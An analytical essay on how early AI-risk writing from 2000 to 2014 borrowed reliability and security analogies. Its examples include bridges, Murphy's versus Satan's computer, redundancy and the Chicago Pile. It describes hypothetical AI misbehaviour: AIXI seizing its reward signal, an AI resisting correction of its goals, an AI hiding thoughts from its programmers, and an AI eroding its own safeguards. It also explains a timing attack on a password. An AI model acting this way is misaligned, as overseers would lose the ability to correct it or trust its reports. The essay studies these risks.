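# Engineering and security analogies in early writing on AI risk, 2000 to 2014

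## Failure by chance and failure by attack

Between 2000 and 2014, a small number of writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, and that people should work on preventing this well before such machines existed. Since there was no such machine to examine, they explained the danger by comparing AI with older technologies. Some chose bridges, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, while others chose ciphers and secure computer systems. A reliability analogy compares AI with a technology that fails through error, wear, chance or misunderstood physics, without anyone trying to make it fail. A bridge, for example, may fall because of a design error, a worn part or an exceptional storm. A security analogy compares AI with a system that an intelligent opponent is trying to break, such as a cipher.

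The most prolific of these writers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky feared recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable, including at rewriting itself, until nobody can correct it. His proposed remedy was "Friendly AI", an AI whose own goals reliably lead it to benefit people and not harm them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gathered much of the case into his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote about confining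 an AI much as one confines a hostile program. Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, who led the institute one after the other, wrote or co-wrote several of its later texts. What these people mostly feared was a machine competently pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly, in a situation that allowed only a single attempt. By 2013 readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had a discussion thread with the title *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*

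### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The best-known names for the two kinds of failure go back to *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham on why people so often get cryptographic protocols wrong. Such a protocol is a short exchange of messages, typically two to five, by which a computer establishes who it is communicating with. Although these programs are small, they argued, they are hard to write correctly because an opponent can alter messages at will. A network under the opponent's control acts like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

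In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, while the mainframe was busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip, so that the machine could check it without the mainframe. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief could steal from another customer even though no component had broken and nobody had cracked the encryption. He used a card-writing machine to change the account number on his own card to the other customer's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the money.

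Another of their examples was a protocol that Needham had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Its flaw went unnoticed for seventeen years, until Gavin Lowe found a new attack in 1995. Anderson and Needham explain the attack using a trick from the mathematician John Conway. A weak player can beat a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two of them at once, white against one and black against the other, and copying the moves across. In Lowe's attack, Alice opens an honest conversation with Charlie. Charlie relays her messages to Bob, passes Bob's challenge back to her, and sends her answer to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. The fix is to put names in the messages.

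Anderson and Needham mention "Murphy's" computer only in passing, as the more common problem that their lessons might help explain. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, spelled out the contrast in the preface to Anderson's textbook, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). He describes ordinary programming as hammering away until the computer does what it should. Writing a reliable program is much harder, because it must keep working despite random errors and mistakes. This is Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will. A secure program must withstand an intelligent and malicious adversary who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

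Reliability is the ability to keep working despite faults that nobody intended. Security is the ability to keep working despite an adversary, meaning an agent that searches for a system's weaknesses and exploits them. The threat model determines which of these an engineer needs. It describes what can go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what that cause can do. In Anderson and Needham's threat model, the adversary, Charlie, controls the network and can read, change and replay anything on it, but he cannot break the ciphers. A bridge's threat model includes wind, traffic and corrosion, but no adversary. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) advises defining the threats before designing any defence, because otherwise one may build a system that resists the wrong adversary.

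Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already drawn this contrast in the 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he described two devils. The "Augustinian" devil is mere disorder, which may take all our resources to understand but does not change to confuse us once we have understood it. The "Manichaean" devil is an opponent who bluffs, hides his policy and changes it as soon as we begin to understand it. Wiener thought that a physicist faces only the Augustinian devil and so can be judged by his best moments, while a chess player has to be judged by his worst.

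### One bad input in 2^64

Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number and fails on exactly one of the 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible inputs. If testers try a million random numbers a second, they will take about 585,000 years on average to find the fault. After a full year of testing, there is still a more than 99.999 percent chance that they haven't found it.

In Murphy's world, where failures happen by chance, a clean test record is useful evidence. If the inputs in daily use are as random as those in the test, users are unlikely to encounter a fault that the test missed.

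An attacker who reads the code can find the fault, a line that compares the input with one fixed number, which is a master password some programmer forgot to remove. He then types in that number. He may not need to read the code. If the program compares the eight bytes of the password one after another and stops at the first mismatch, it takes very slightly longer to respond when the first byte is correct. The attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one with the slowest response, and moves on to the second byte. If he can measure the delays, he needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries.

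Yudkowsky later used a more extreme version in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A hypothetical system has roughly 10^2,400 possible one-kilobyte inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. If the system receives a billion random inputs a second, it will not receive one of these before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the system may find one.

A little notation shows what has changed. Write P(x) for the probability that input x turns up, and θ(x) for the probability that the system fails when it does. The rate of failure in use is then

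Σ P(x) θ(x), summed over all inputs x.

When inputs arise by chance, P(x) does not depend on θ(x). An adversary chooses P(x) and will put all the weight on the input with the largest θ(x) he can find. If he searches well, the failure rate he can cause is close to the maximum of θ(x). For the program with the forgotten password, the sum is 2^-64 and the maximum is 1. Random testing estimates the sum but provides very little information about the maximum.

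This is one reason the same evidence counts for much less in security. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, a chapter of his textbook, Anderson writes that the skills of system engineering, including testing, are necessary but deal only with error and mischance, not malice. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online article by Yudkowsky and others, states the difference in logical terms. A bridge designer looks for a design that stays up, while a designer of secure systems looks for one that defeats every attack within the opponents' reach. The failure of all the attacks tried so far is only probabilistic evidence about the rest. Fred Schneider finds the same gap in what he calls assurance arguments, the evidence that a system will behave as intended. It may be possible to show that a system resists a given list of attacks, but the owner wants to know whether it resists the attackers, and nobody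 knows how to derive everything an attacker might try. Schneider therefore prefers arguments based on how the system works to arguments based on the developers' qualifications or the process they followed.

### Three backup channels

The other standard way to guard against failure is to have spares. Suppose a spacecraft has three control channels, any one of which can fly it, and each fails once in 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, their probabilities multiply. The chance that all three fail on the same mission is then 10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-9, or one in a billion.

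That estimate assumes the three channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each channel's failures comes from something that affects all three at once, such as a shared power supply. Then, even without an attack, all three fail together about once in 10,000 missions, which is a hundred thousand times as often as if their failures were independent.

There is experimental evidence that independence is hard to achieve even without an opponent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification, for deciding when to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the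 others succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed together. People working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. The experiment used students and a single problem, so its exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but it refutes the idea that having different people write programs separately is enough to make their failures independent.

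Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for two components, A and B, that meet the same inputs:

P(both fail) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here Q_A and Q_B are the average failure rates, and the covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. They report that in some software experiments the covariance was much larger than the product of Q_A and Q_B. The covariance can also be negative if the designers choose components with complementary weaknesses, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

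An adversary makes the matter worse because he chooses the input. If the spacecraft's three channels share a flaw that someone knows about and can trigger, he can make all three fail when he chooses, and the one-in-a-billion figure is useless to the owner. For the same reason, Fred Schneider holds that plain copying makes a system more tolerant of faults but no more tolerant of attack, because whatever compromised one copy would probably compromise the next. Copies also give a thief more places to steal a secret from. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who protects a password file with seven keys in seven hiding places. An attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which would let him read the other five as well.

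Redundancy can help against attack, but how much it helps depends on the threat model as well as the number of spares. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system, which are meant to keep the service going as long as any one of them survives. Because the servers are at scattered sites, the arrangement protects very well against fire and flood. An attacker who has to storm each building, or guess a separate password for each server, needs nearly thirteen times the effort. The extra servers add almost no protection against an attacker who has found a back door common to all of them.

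Safety margins behave similarly. A safety margin is strength built in beyond the greatest load expected, so it depends on someone being able to predict that load. A month after an accidental blackout cut power to as many as 50 million people in the American Northeast, Schneier (2003) gave the example of a town planning its fire stations. The town can work out how many it needs for the fires that are likely to break out, but a pyromaniac can set off more alarms than those stations can handle. Extra stations help somewhat by making his task more laborious, but he still decides how large the load will be.

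Some writers dispute that the two kinds of failure belong to separate disciplines. Financial Cryptography's *Security is a subset of Reliability* (2008) states its thesis in its title. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate" describes only how a failure comes about. The system's owner still does not know when the next successful break-in will occur, and probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. They admit that there is next to nothing to extrapolate from for one-off attacks by hostile governments, and that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. Schneier himself says that the defences are largely the same. Backups work whether a clerk or a worm deleted the file, and better isolation of power plants stops a blackout from spreading whatever started it. These arguments seem right, and they show that the remedies overlap and that the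 same mathematics can describe both cases. But they do not restore the assumption that made the random tests and the multiplied probabilities so reassuring, which is that the inputs arrive without regard to where the faults are.

### A search without ill will

The attacks in these examples depend less on malice than they appear to. In the case of the program with the forgotten master password, a second program could replace the thief, with the sole instruction to find the inputs that take longest to process. This second program has no goal involving passwords and no representation of an owner it might harm. It would try 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, move on to the second byte, and reach the master password after the same 2,048 tries.

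Processes of this kind are common. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to a drug without intending the patient any harm. Wiener noted in *Cybernetics and Society* that natural selection only varies organisms and removes the ill-adapted ones, yet the result appears purposeful, and that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described machines in which the same thing happens. Natural selection doesn't exactly match either of Wiener's devils. It doesn't bluff like the Manichaean devil, but the Augustinian devil should stay beaten, and a population of bacteria does not.

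Yudkowsky stated the general point in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, through a character who works in computer security: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Optimization here means any systematic pressure towards particular outcomes. This pressure can push a system into states that its designers never imagined and that random use would almost never reach. Arbital applies this to AI. If everything goes right, an AI is not its makers' adversary, but a strong search for whatever scores best by its goal still produces many of the failures that cryptographers meet. The article's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter assumed that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that the agent could obtain more reward by seizing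 the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because the design specifies that the agent maximises reward.

A search of this kind resembles an attack because the inputs it produces depend on where the system's faults are. Random tests and multiplying the probabilities of separate failures therefore mislead just as they do with a thief. But the search need not hide what it is doing or wait for the worst moment, unless doing so scores better. The resemblance is also less close when the search is weak or when no gap in the system would serve its goal, since it will then leave most gaps unexploited.

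## Bridges, safety margins and the refusal to treat AI as an enemy

Yudkowsky (2001) proposed giving an AI goals that it could not advance by getting around its safeguards, and making those goals robust enough to survive many kinds of fault. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length text that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001, is the first long statement of the reliability analogy. It also openly attacks the habit of thinking of AI as an enemy.

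### The load on a toll bridge

The analogy starts with a toll bridge, whose planners have to guard against opposite mistakes. A cautious revenue estimate assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, because too little traffic would ruin the investors. A cautious engineer assumes ten times as many as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, because too much traffic would bring down the bridge.

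A design load is the weight that engineers build a bridge to bear. It can be right even if that much traffic is unlikely, because it isn't a forecast. Yudkowsky wanted people to read extreme assumptions about AI in the same way. He thought someone designing an AI's goals should assume that the AI will go from human to far superhuman ability within weeks or hours, and that it will control advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. Someone forecasting the future of technology might consider it more cautious to assume that AI will improve slowly and keep needing people.

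Yudkowsky gave two reasons. The first is that a bridge safe for tanks is also safe for minivans, but not vice versa. Likewise, an AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly if it ran a city's traffic system, while the reverse may not hold. The second is the stakes. A traffic AI could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with nanotechnology could endanger everyone. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1 percent chance of an AI with nanotechnology puts six million lives at stake on average, roughly as many as if a traffic AI were certain. Yudkowsky did not take this arithmetic literally, but he thought it showed that designers should choose which scenarios to prepare for by their stakes as well as their probability.

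The comparison with tanks is weaker than it looks, because a bridge that holds the heaviest vehicle also holds lighter ones, while the dangers of AI do not all increase with intelligence. Yudkowsky himself expected a more intelligent AI to make fewer blunders, and he discussed a young AI with enough power to do damage but too little understanding to foresee it. Such an AI might drop a refrigerator out of a third-floor window because it had given the action no more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. Goals that would be safe in a superintelligence could still be dangerous in this machine, so a designer has to check less capable versions of an AI as well as the most capable one.

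Yudkowsky also believed that AI would most likely go from human to superhuman ability very quickly (a fast takeoff). The bridge argument requires only that a fast takeoff be possible, so a reader who expects slow progress can still accept it.

### What the designer should assume

Yudkowsky listed his "conservative" assumptions in two tables, each beside the easier assumption that it replaces. These are the main ones:

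| Question | Easier assumption | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help or real-world experiments | Rapidly, and under its own direction |
| When can this begin? | Near human-level intelligence | Before the system has general intelligence |
| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| What must Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in the AI's mind and outlook | Drastic changes |
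| How much power does the AI have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology |
| How good are its hardware and software? | Reliable | Error-prone or buggy |
| If there are many AIs, how many must go wrong to do great harm? | A majority | One, possibly among millions |
| How well do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

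Each assumption in the last column rules out something a designer might have relied on. If takeoff lasts only hours, the programmers have no time to study one version of the AI before the next replaces it. If the AI can make whatever it needs, it has no reason to trade with people, so mutual benefit will not keep it peaceful. If one harmful AI among millions can do severe damage, having a well-behaved majority is not enough to protect people. In two other rows, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could count on switching off a faulty first version, and that an AI could probably hide harmful thoughts if it tried.

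The assumption about the programmers has no counterpart in the toll bridge example. Yudkowsky asked the designer of an AI to allow for being wrong about what the AI is for. Bridge engineers allow for bad workmanship and mistakes in their own calculations, but not for being wrong about what a bridge is for.

He also thought caution could go too far, because one can always add assumptions until the problem has no solution. If the first AI to improve itself were stupid enough, he was not sure any amount of programming or training could give it lasting goals. He thought Friendliness would be substantially harder to achieve in AIs bred by having populations of them compete and evolve. His advice was not to use evolution, just as a bridge engineer might refuse to build on a swamp.

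### Goals that survive a flipped bit

The remedy that goes with these assumptions is overdesign, or building the AI's goals to withstand more damage than anyone expects. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the bitflip, in which radiation changes a single 0 in a computer to a 1 or the reverse. He expected the first AIs to run on fairly ordinary multiprocessor machines, but he thought it fair to demand a method that would also work on irregular parallel hardware prone to radiation errors. In his view, Friendliness should survive bitflips, changes that had reached only part of the system, and "any number of programming errors".

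He demanded so much because an AI that rewrites itself will change itself far more than radiation would. If one flipped bit can turn it against people, its goals are probably too fragile to survive a redesign of its whole mind. Resistance to bitflips is therefore a minimum requirement, and he thought it might take little effort once an AI could write the necessary code itself.

For the bitflip alone, engineers can calculate a safety margin. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and goes by the majority, and suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. If the flips are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

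3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10^-12, where p = 10^-6.

If three in a trillion is still too high, the engineer can store five copies.

Copies do not protect against the programmers' own mistakes, because every copy would share them. Yudkowsky recognised this problem in the case of an AI that begins to suspect its programmers are deluded about morality. Everything they told it, including any rules meant to steady it in such a crisis, comes from the same suspect source, so adding more rules cannot settle the doubt.

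Yudkowsky's solution was to change how the AI regards its own goals. An AI with three goals that it treats as correct by definition would resist if its programmers decided to delete the third. It would predict that its future self will work for all three goals if it resists and for only two if it gives in, and by its present goals the first outcome is better. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and treat the programmers' statements as evidence. It would then have a reason to welcome a correction, because the correction would help it learn what Friendliness is.

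He extended the idea to the AI's code. The AI would regard itself as the last link in a chain running from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to the finished program, and it would try to undo any errors introduced by accident along the way. If someone means to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r", the sensible response is to delete the "q", since the typo is no reason to prefer "frqiendly". Likewise, an AI that found that a flipped bit had changed one of its goals would have no reason to adopt the altered goal.

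A series of imaginary conversations shows the purpose of each part of the design. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI proposes to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first version refuses correction because changing its goals would mean fewer copies. The second aims to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest by then. The last version asks before acting, because it reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if its plan is right, while obliterating the Midwest by mistake would do a great deal.

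The remaining problem is that people might be wrong about morality in a way that none of them can see. Yudkowsky's answer was a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Under this rule, an AI that concluded that human moral thinking was worthless would also have to distrust its own purpose, which came from that thinking, so the conclusion would give it no grounds to act on its own. He admitted that the rule is probably flawed, since it never reaches a first cause that is valid in itself, and he called his overall solution "still very tentative".

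Yudkowsky had reason to design for his own mistakes. Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a new account of what Friendliness should aim at. He joked that the account would last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that the insight had taken two days.

The purpose of all this effort was a safety margin, like the one an engineer builds into a bridge. Yudkowsky wanted to "oversolve" the problem and be able to say afterwards that the result had never been in doubt. He wrote that heroes disarm the bomb with three seconds left on the timer only in Hollywood. He argued that there would always be one more surprise, so people who expected to win narrowly would probably lose.

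### Djinns and golems

The dangers described so far are faults rather than opponents, and Yudkowsky defended this view in a chapter called "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude". The adversarial attitude is the habit of worrying that an AI will rebel or betray us as a person might. Yudkowsky traced it to our ancestors, who lived in tribes where rank helped decide who got food and mates, and so evolved to resent low status and watch for treachery. He argued that this kind of resentment is a complex mental mechanism, which a computer program will not have unless someone or something puts it there. An AI might still try to exterminate humanity, but it would not do so out of a sense of injustice.

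Much of the worry about AI at the time took the form of stories about wishes, which Yudkowsky divided into two kinds. In the diabolic kind, a djinn or devil must obey the letter of an order but has wishes of its own, so it picks the reading that suits it. For example, a man asks for renewed youth and becomes a baby. In the golemic kind, the servant means no harm but does not understand, like the golems in Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay* that dig a ditch ten miles long or polish dishes until they are paper-thin.

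He explained the difference by treating a wish as a region in the space of possible interpretations. Readings near the centre fit both the spirit and the letter of the wish, while those around the edges fit only the letter. A djinn's existing inclinations push it towards the edge, whereas a golem cannot tell which readings are better and lands somewhere at random.

People usually respond to such stories by wording the wish more carefully, adding a clause for each disaster they can think of. Yudkowsky thought this a waste of time. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't worry that they might misread "crossing" and pave the street over, or spend the rest of their life walking back and forth. They need no clauses because the wish is their own. He made a similar reply to critics who imagined an AI that, when asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics,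 turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone. He argued that the story frightens people only because they know this would be wrong, and that an AI would know it too if it could fully understand whatever lets people recognize that.

Yudkowsky called the resulting aim "unity of will". He wanted programmers to work out what in their own minds produces a wish and build that into the AI, so that it arrives at the same wish by itself instead of following an order. Bridge engineers don't have this option, since AI is the one technology that "can be given a conscience", as Alex_Altair puts it in *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki article about Yudkowsky's text. Because programmers have faults of their own, the AI should agree with an idealised and altruistic human being rather than with its programmers as they are. Yudkowsky predicted that the best programmers would at some point seriously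 try to become Friendly themselves, since people can observe how one decision grows out of another only in their own minds.

Yudkowsky's division of the stories leaves out an important case. By his own definition, the diabolic servant needs only an existing tendency that pushes it towards the edge of the wish, and that tendency does not have to involve resentment. An AI that searches hard for whatever scores best by a slightly wrong goal would have one. Yudkowsky granted that "some of the better speculations" dealt with unforeseen tendencies of this inhuman kind, but he dismissed most diabolic stories as fairy tales about human malice. That criticism is fair to the stories, but it does not address the danger from an AI that searches this way without ill will.

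### Safeguards that the AI helps to build

Yudkowsky objected to defences against a hostile AI mainly because they come into play too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." People imagine layers of safeguards to stop things an AI would try only long after it had begun to go wrong.

The claim rests on the AI's ability to rewrite itself. Suppose programmers insert code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe it, but a more mature one will examine its beliefs, notice that this one does not fit with the rest, and remove it. The same would happen to a rule that the AI had no reason of its own to keep. The programmers could add an inhibition to protect the rule and another to protect the inhibition, but every increase in the AI's intelligence would then threaten the whole arrangement, so the programmers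 would come to prefer a stupid AI. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

By contrast, the AI will restore features that it wants. If someone replaces a fast sorting program inside the AI with a slow one, the AI will put the fast one back, and if it has lost all memory of the fast one, it will eventually invent it again. Yudkowsky concluded that safeguards would last only if the AI would rebuild them after losing them.

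This reasoning applies to an AI that can read and rewrite all of its own code. It gives little reason to reject constraints on a weaker system, and Yudkowsky recommended an automatic brake on any program that suddenly began to improve itself much faster than usual. So his argument is only against relying on coercion for long.

Yudkowsky rejected the adversarial attitude toward AI but still asked for safeguards. He distinguished the adversarial paranoid, who wants safeguards because he expects the AI to turn on him, from the professional paranoid, who wants them because complicated new machines malfunction. He put himself in the second group, and said he expected everything to go wrong at the same time and something unforeseen to wreck whatever was left. He thought a Friendly AI should share the professional's worry, since a bitflip or a programming error could turn it into something that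 it would itself regard as harmful. He would take away the licence of any programmer who spoke of "controlling" the AI when the task was to work with it to guard against a breakdown in its thinking.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could have good reason to help restrain itself. A person in that position would probably insist on their own good character, a tendency he thought was also a product of evolution. He suggested asking the AI about another AI much like it. It would presumably answer that the other AI was new and untested and ought to have safeguards, and an AI with no bias in its own favour should give the same answer about itself. If the chance of a malfunction is significant, a safeguard that slightly hampers a Friendly AI and greatly hampers a harmful one is worth having by the AI's own standards.

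His most detailed example is a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. Hiding something could sometimes be right, for instance if the programmers were about to damage the AI by mistake. But suppose, for illustration, that a future version of the AI decides 1,000 times that it ought to hide something, and that 10 of those decisions are correct and 990 result from a malfunction. A safeguard that prevents all 1,000 gives up 10 good outcomes to avoid 990 bad ones. A safeguard that the AI could switch off whenever it thought hiding was justified would prevent none of them, because it thinks so every time. The present AI should therefore prefer the safeguard that its future self cannot overrule.

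Yudkowsky's "poor man's flight recorder" might be a log of an AI's thoughts, written in a form people can read and kept in storage that the AI cannot alter. A full flight recorder would record every input to the AI with exact timing, from its first moment of operation, so that investigators could reconstruct its state of mind at any instant. Yudkowsky thought only projects with very large budgets could afford one.

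The argument works only if the AI agrees to the log while it is still Friendly and can still judge its own reliability, or accept the programmers' judgement of it. An AI that has already gone wrong has no such reason to help. The argument also depends on the claim that an AI would have no bias in its own favour. In 2001 this was an inference from evolutionary psychology, and no AI existed to test it on.

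### What is the load on a mind?

An engineer designing a toll bridge can estimate the heaviest traffic in tons and knows how steel fails under too much weight. Planning for ten times the expected load is meaningful because load and strength can both be measured. To talk about a safety margin for an AI's goals, we would need to say what counts as a load on those goals and how they fail under it.

Yudkowsky could give the safety margin a unit in one case, the automatic brake. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day should stop improving and call its programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements, a margin of fifty ordinary days. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. But he pointed out that the number of improvements is a poor measure of danger. The brake would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or one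 that finished before the count reached 50,000.

He also hoped that failures would give warning, as a bridge may crack before it falls. He expected about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI act in an unfriendly way, and several dozen obvious catastrophes in its goals before one that nobody noticed. He reasoned that if the programmers had never seen an innocent mistake ruin the AI's goals, they could be fairly confident that it had not happened unseen. He offered no evidence for these ratios. He also described a "Nightmare Scenario" that would reverse them, in which an early error invisibly destroys the AI's goals when the AI is too immature to find the error but clever enough to conceal it.

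Yudkowsky's nearest equivalent to driving loaded trucks onto a new bridge was the "wisdom tournament". The AI would work out what it would have done with half its mind switched off, with false information, with deliberate bugs and biases, and without its makers' safeguards. If it still made the right decisions under moral stress "that would have broken Gandhi", people would have good grounds to trust it. An AI might pass merely because its makers had prepared it for the problems in the test, so Yudkowsky required it to find a way to solve each one using no more advance knowledge of the answer than a human had when first solving it.

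The text's best answer to the question of load is that the load is whatever can mislead a mind about right and wrong, and strength is measured against how much of it a good human can withstand. Yudkowsky also compared the AI with a human in his standard for going ahead, which was that the risk of the AI's goals failing should be smaller than the risk from a human mind copied into a computer and raised to superintelligence.

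A comparison of this kind can show which of two candidates to prefer, but not whether either is strong enough, since nobody has seen a human mind under such a load. Yudkowsky's rule for running the tournaments safely has a similar weakness. He wanted one layer of protection against problems twice as bad as expected and a second against problems ten times as bad. Anyone can check whether the second layer is five times as strong as the first when the load is trucks, but nobody can say what "twice as bad" would mean for a mistaken philosophy.

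The design really depends on repair, though, rather than on a margin of strength. Yudkowsky did not need to know how large the programmers' errors would be if the AI would find and correct them, and he thought an AI with a sound core could recover from any number of mistakes nearer the surface. This is a reasonable way to deal with unknown loads, and bridges cannot repair themselves. But it makes safety depend entirely on the part that does the repairing. His glossary defines a catastrophic failure of Friendliness as an error that destroys, disables or bypasses the means of recovering from errors. He had no figure for the repairing part corresponding to the engineer's ten, and no backup if it failed.

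Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote in 2001 as someone who intended to build such an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he later faulted his past self, "Eliezer2001", for not saying "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He thought the main reason was that he could not bear being unable to say he was ready to start coding.

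## Reactors and the need to succeed at the first attempt

Yudkowsky's next major comparison was with a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction feeds itself, as recursive self-improvement would, whereas a bridge does nothing to increase its load. Yudkowsky (2006) made the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky was answering people who took AI research's reputation for being very slow as a reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent.

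### Fifty-seven layers

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium into a pile in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago sports field, nine years after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". When a uranium atom splits, or fissions, it releases neutrons, which may split other uranium atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. At 1 the pile is critical, meaning that the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 the reaction grows. A larger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons escape through the surface. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

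A crew under Herbert Anderson finished layer 57 of the pile on the night of 1 December 1942. Control rods, wooden strips covered with cadmium, absorbed neutrons and prevented a self-sustaining chain reaction. Anderson took out all but one, measured the radiation to confirm that the pile was ready, then put the rods back, padlocked them and went home.

The next morning Fermi had the last rod drawn about halfway out. The counters clicked faster, and he correctly predicted that the line on the recorder would rise to a certain point and stop. He had the rod moved out another foot and then six inches at a time. Shortly before noon an emergency rod crashed into the pile and shut it down because the trip point was too low, as Fermi later explained in a memoir, *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*. He sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the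 line would not level off. It kept climbing, and the team had to change the recorder's scale repeatedly.

Yudkowsky drew two morals from this story. One is that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of the thing researched. Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it existed, neutrons set the speed of the reaction. Likewise, decades of slow work on AI would not show that an AI able to rewrite itself would be slow.

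The other moral is that a tiny difference in k can matter enormously. Yudkowsky asked readers to compare an AI in which each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the first AI, a single improvement starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, improvements before dying out. In the second, the expected number of improvements per generation doubles about every 1,155 generations, and after 100,000 generations it has grown by a factor of about 10^26. The physicists had added material steadily, with no large addition of uranium at the end, and Yudkowsky thought that steady work on AI could produce an equally abrupt result.

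This arithmetic assumes that k stays the same across generations. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute paper (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), acknowledged that an AI might find the easiest improvements first and then face diminishing returns. For example, if each improvement at first leads to 1.5 others, and this number falls by 0.1 with every generation, the generations grow to about 3.6 times their original size and then shrink. The paper still treated a fast rise as likely, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. But nobody had measured k for an AI. The pile shows that a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, which answers the doubters' argument from slow research, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold.

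### Prompt critical

Fermi was able to raise k above 1 and still have time to give orders because of a fact that Yudkowsky's account leaves out. Most of the neutrons from a fission come out at once, and physicists call them prompt neutrons. A few come out later, as fragments of the split atom decay. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons are only 0.65 percent of the total, but they take about 12.5 seconds on average to appear. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) calculates their effect in a reactor where a generation of prompt neutrons takes 0.00005 seconds. The average time from one generation to the next becomes

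(0.9935 × 0.00005 s) + (0.0065 × 12.5 s) ≈ 0.0813 s.

The few late neutrons make the average generation about 1,600 times longer. With k at 1.0006, the reaction in such a reactor doubles in about a minute and a half. If all the neutrons were prompt, it would double in about six hundredths of a second and grow more than a hundred-thousandfold within one second. The real pile also had a k of about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported that its intensity doubled roughly every minute, which made it rather easy to hold the pile steady by hand.

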